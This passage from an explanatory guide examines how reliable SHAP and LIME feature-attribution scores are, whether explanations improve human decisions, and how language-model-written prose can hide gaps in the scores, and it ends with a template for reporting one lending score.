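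Such claims could still turn out to be right if the model has learned the true relationships. To test this, Wang and colleagues simulated 81 datasets from known formulas and trained an accurate model on each. They then checked two things:

- For direction, they shifted one feature and checked whether the true outcome moved the way the explanation implied. Guessing would be right about half the time.
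- For strength, they ranked the features by average score and measured how well this ranking correlated with the one the same tool gives when it explains the true formula.

Both tools did well on average, and SHAP got the direction right more often than LIME. But in the worst cases, SHAP's correlation for strength fell to about 0.5, and LIME got the direction right only about half the time. With real data, a researcher has no formula to compare the scores with and can't easily tell whether their dataset is one of these worst cases.

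Models with similar accuracy can rank features differently, so accuracy alone doesn't show which ranking to trust. Wang and colleagues compared the ten best models for each dataset, all within 3 percentage points of each other in accuracy. In one dataset, a feature ranked first in one model and 11th of 20 in another. They suggest treating this kind of disagreement as a warning sign. When the models' SHAP rankings agreed more closely, those rankings also tended to be closer to the true one, with a correlation of 0.79 across datasets. Agreement was a much weaker guide to the direction of a feature's effect, with a correlation of 0.33.

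The simulations were also easier than many real problems. Each dataset had at most one pair of correlated features, while a pipeline with constructed features can have dozens. The datasets also included everything that affected the outcome, apart from a little random noise. Ordinary lending records can omit a cause, such as the unrecorded job loss, so even perfect results in the simulations would not have justified causal claims from those records.

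Wang and colleagues recommend using the scores to suggest hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with other methods. They cite a study of restaurant survival that used SHAP to find promising features and then estimated their effects with a method designed for causal questions.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

Training in data science doesn't prevent misreadings. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using SHAP and a readable additive model, and surveyed 197. The data scientists trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

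More recent studies have measured people's decisions. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), 37 people, including five professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases from five datasets about fraud, credit, income and maternal health. They saw the model's risk score, either alone or with a chart of the four largest SHAP scores and short written reasons. They then decided whether the case was a risk and rated their confidence. The study collected 3,735 reviews and compared eight ways of filling in absent features, six of which are shown here.

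| Absent features filled with | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background rows (marginal filling) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Background values, drawn separately for each feature | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values from similar cases (conditional filling) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Values that would change the prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |

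These are odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, 1 means no difference from seeing no explanation, and for clarity, 1 means no difference from the average explanation.

None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy. Confidence rose most with conditional filling, prediction-changing values and averages. With marginal filling, SHAP's usual method, the odds ratio was 1.11, which is compatible with no effect. That result doesn't support the conclusion by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues that explanations consistently raised confidence.

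The study doesn't rule out a useful gain in accuracy either. For the version with the highest estimate, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.81 to 1.74. If people got 75% of cases right without an explanation, they could get anywhere from 71% to 84% right with one.

The explanations were also approximate, because a neural network predicted the Shapley values to save time. The network's top feature matched that of a more careful calculation in 80% of cases for marginal filling, but only 63% for conditional filling and 53% for prediction-changing values. The last two were among the versions that raised confidence most, and they were also the most likely to show the wrong top feature.

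In other experiments, explanations improved people's decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two studies in which people judged texts with help from an AI. When the task was to spot deceptive texts, all three types of explanation improved people's performance. The participants could read the texts for themselves, so the benefit may not carry over to scores for columns in a table.

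### When a language model words the explanation

Many readers prefer prose to a chart of scores. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) added text written by a language model to seven kinds of explanation chart, including SHAP and LIME. On a five-point scale, people's ratings of their own understanding rose by 0.35 and of their trust by 0.26. In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), a preliminary study, lay readers rated the clarity of SHAP charts at 1.55. The rating rose to 2.64 with generic text and 3.28 with text adapted to the context. Doctors' ratings rose less, from 3.25 to 4.2.

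In the factorial study *From XAI to Stories*, Lukassen and colleagues generated 660 explanations of electricity forecasts, varying the forecasting model, the language model, the prompt and whether the prompt included SHAP scores, LIME scores or neither. Two language models rated the explanations from 1 to 5. Those based on SHAP or LIME averaged 4.28, and those written without scores averaged 4.24. The choice of language model mattered far more, with averages from 3.90 to 4.66. A text can evidently get a high rating without any information about which features the forecast relied on, so these ratings don't show that people understood the model better.

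A follow-up study, *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the prose helped with five tasks. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, two older language models, stood in for human readers. In one task, the models estimated the size of the forecast's error. They always saw the SHAP scores. Sometimes they also saw prose about the same week or, as a placebo, about a different week.

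| | Correct | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No prose | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Prose about the right week | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Prose about a different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, and the placebo raised confidence almost as much as the real text. In another task, the researchers altered past consumption figures to make the forecasts unreliable. The language models flagged 30% of these forecasts without prose and 15% with it. They correctly accepted 95% of the forecasts based on unaltered data without prose and 98% with it.

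Language models may be poor substitutes for people in such tests. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), a language model's yes-or-no answers matched people's only about 60% of the time. But the study's 28 human participants showed a similar pattern. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. The participants read a language model's explanations of its own answers, not SHAP scores.

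### What fluent wording can hide

A sample explanation from the factorial study shows how prose can leave out important information. The forecast was 175 kWh, 23 above the base value of 152. The SHAP scores listed with it add up to only 5 because the list omits four of the seven past weeks that the forecasting model used, so those four weeks must account for the other 18. The language model named last week's consumption, at +12, as the main driver and didn't mention the gap.

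It also added reasons that were not in the scores, such as people spending more time at home on holidays. It concluded from a score of −8 for the week of the year that consumption is typically lower in mid-October, but the score can't support that claim about the data.

The text included a warning about uncertainty only for the forecast, with a stated typical error of 20 to 25 kWh. The prompt contained no information about how much the scores might change with other background data or a retrained model, so the language model couldn't include it. A reader could easily assume that the warning covered the explanation too.

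*NEURON* (2026) is a system that writes clinical explanations from SHAP scores. Over 30 runs, the scores shifted slightly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original scores, while the prose named essentially the same factors each time. This consistency is reassuring if the shifts don't matter, but a list of factors in prose doesn't show whether the top two are nearly tied or far apart.

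A safer design is to have ordinary code insert the scores, ranges and warnings, and let the language model write only the surrounding text. Lukassen and colleagues also suggest showing a separate warning about unusual inputs before the prose.

### A template for reporting one score

The report on a score should contain enough for someone else to check it. The numbers in this example are made up.

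| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Feature | Debt-to-income ratio: total recorded debt divided by yearly income before tax. For this applicant, 20,000 / 40,000 = 0.50. Neither value is an estimate. |
| Prediction | 34% risk of default, from model version 12 |
| Reference | 500 applicants from the past year, with an average predicted risk of 26% |
| Method | Interventional TreeSHAP on the model-ready features, in percentage points |
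| Score and range | +5.1 with all 500 reference applicants; +4.2 to +6.0 over 20 runs with 100 of them each. The ratio ranked first in 17 runs and second in 3. |
| Tests | Known answer: passed. Size: 189 of 200 cases passed. Direction: 184 of 200 passed. |
| Specific change | With a debt of 15,000 and everything else the same, the model predicts 29%. |
| Not supported | That borrowers with high ratios default more often, that repaying debt would make this applicant less likely to default, or that the model ignores features with low scores |

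If the model also receives debt or income as a separate column, the report should state this and discuss conditional scores too, as Sarpong and Commey recommend for columns related by a formula.

An applicant needs a shorter version: "Your debt is 50% of your yearly income. Compared with 500 recent applicants, this raised our model's estimate of your risk by about 4 to 6 percentage points. If your debt were 15,000, the estimate would be 29% instead of 34%. These figures describe our model's estimate and do not show how repaying debt would affect your actual chance of default."

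The lender still needs to test the notice's wording with the people who will receive it, since even the plainly worded features in Zytek and colleagues' child-welfare project confused social workers. The lender could show the notice to a few dozen people and ask which of the three claims it supports. If many choose the claim about cause and effect, the lender should rewrite the notice, even if they say it is clear.
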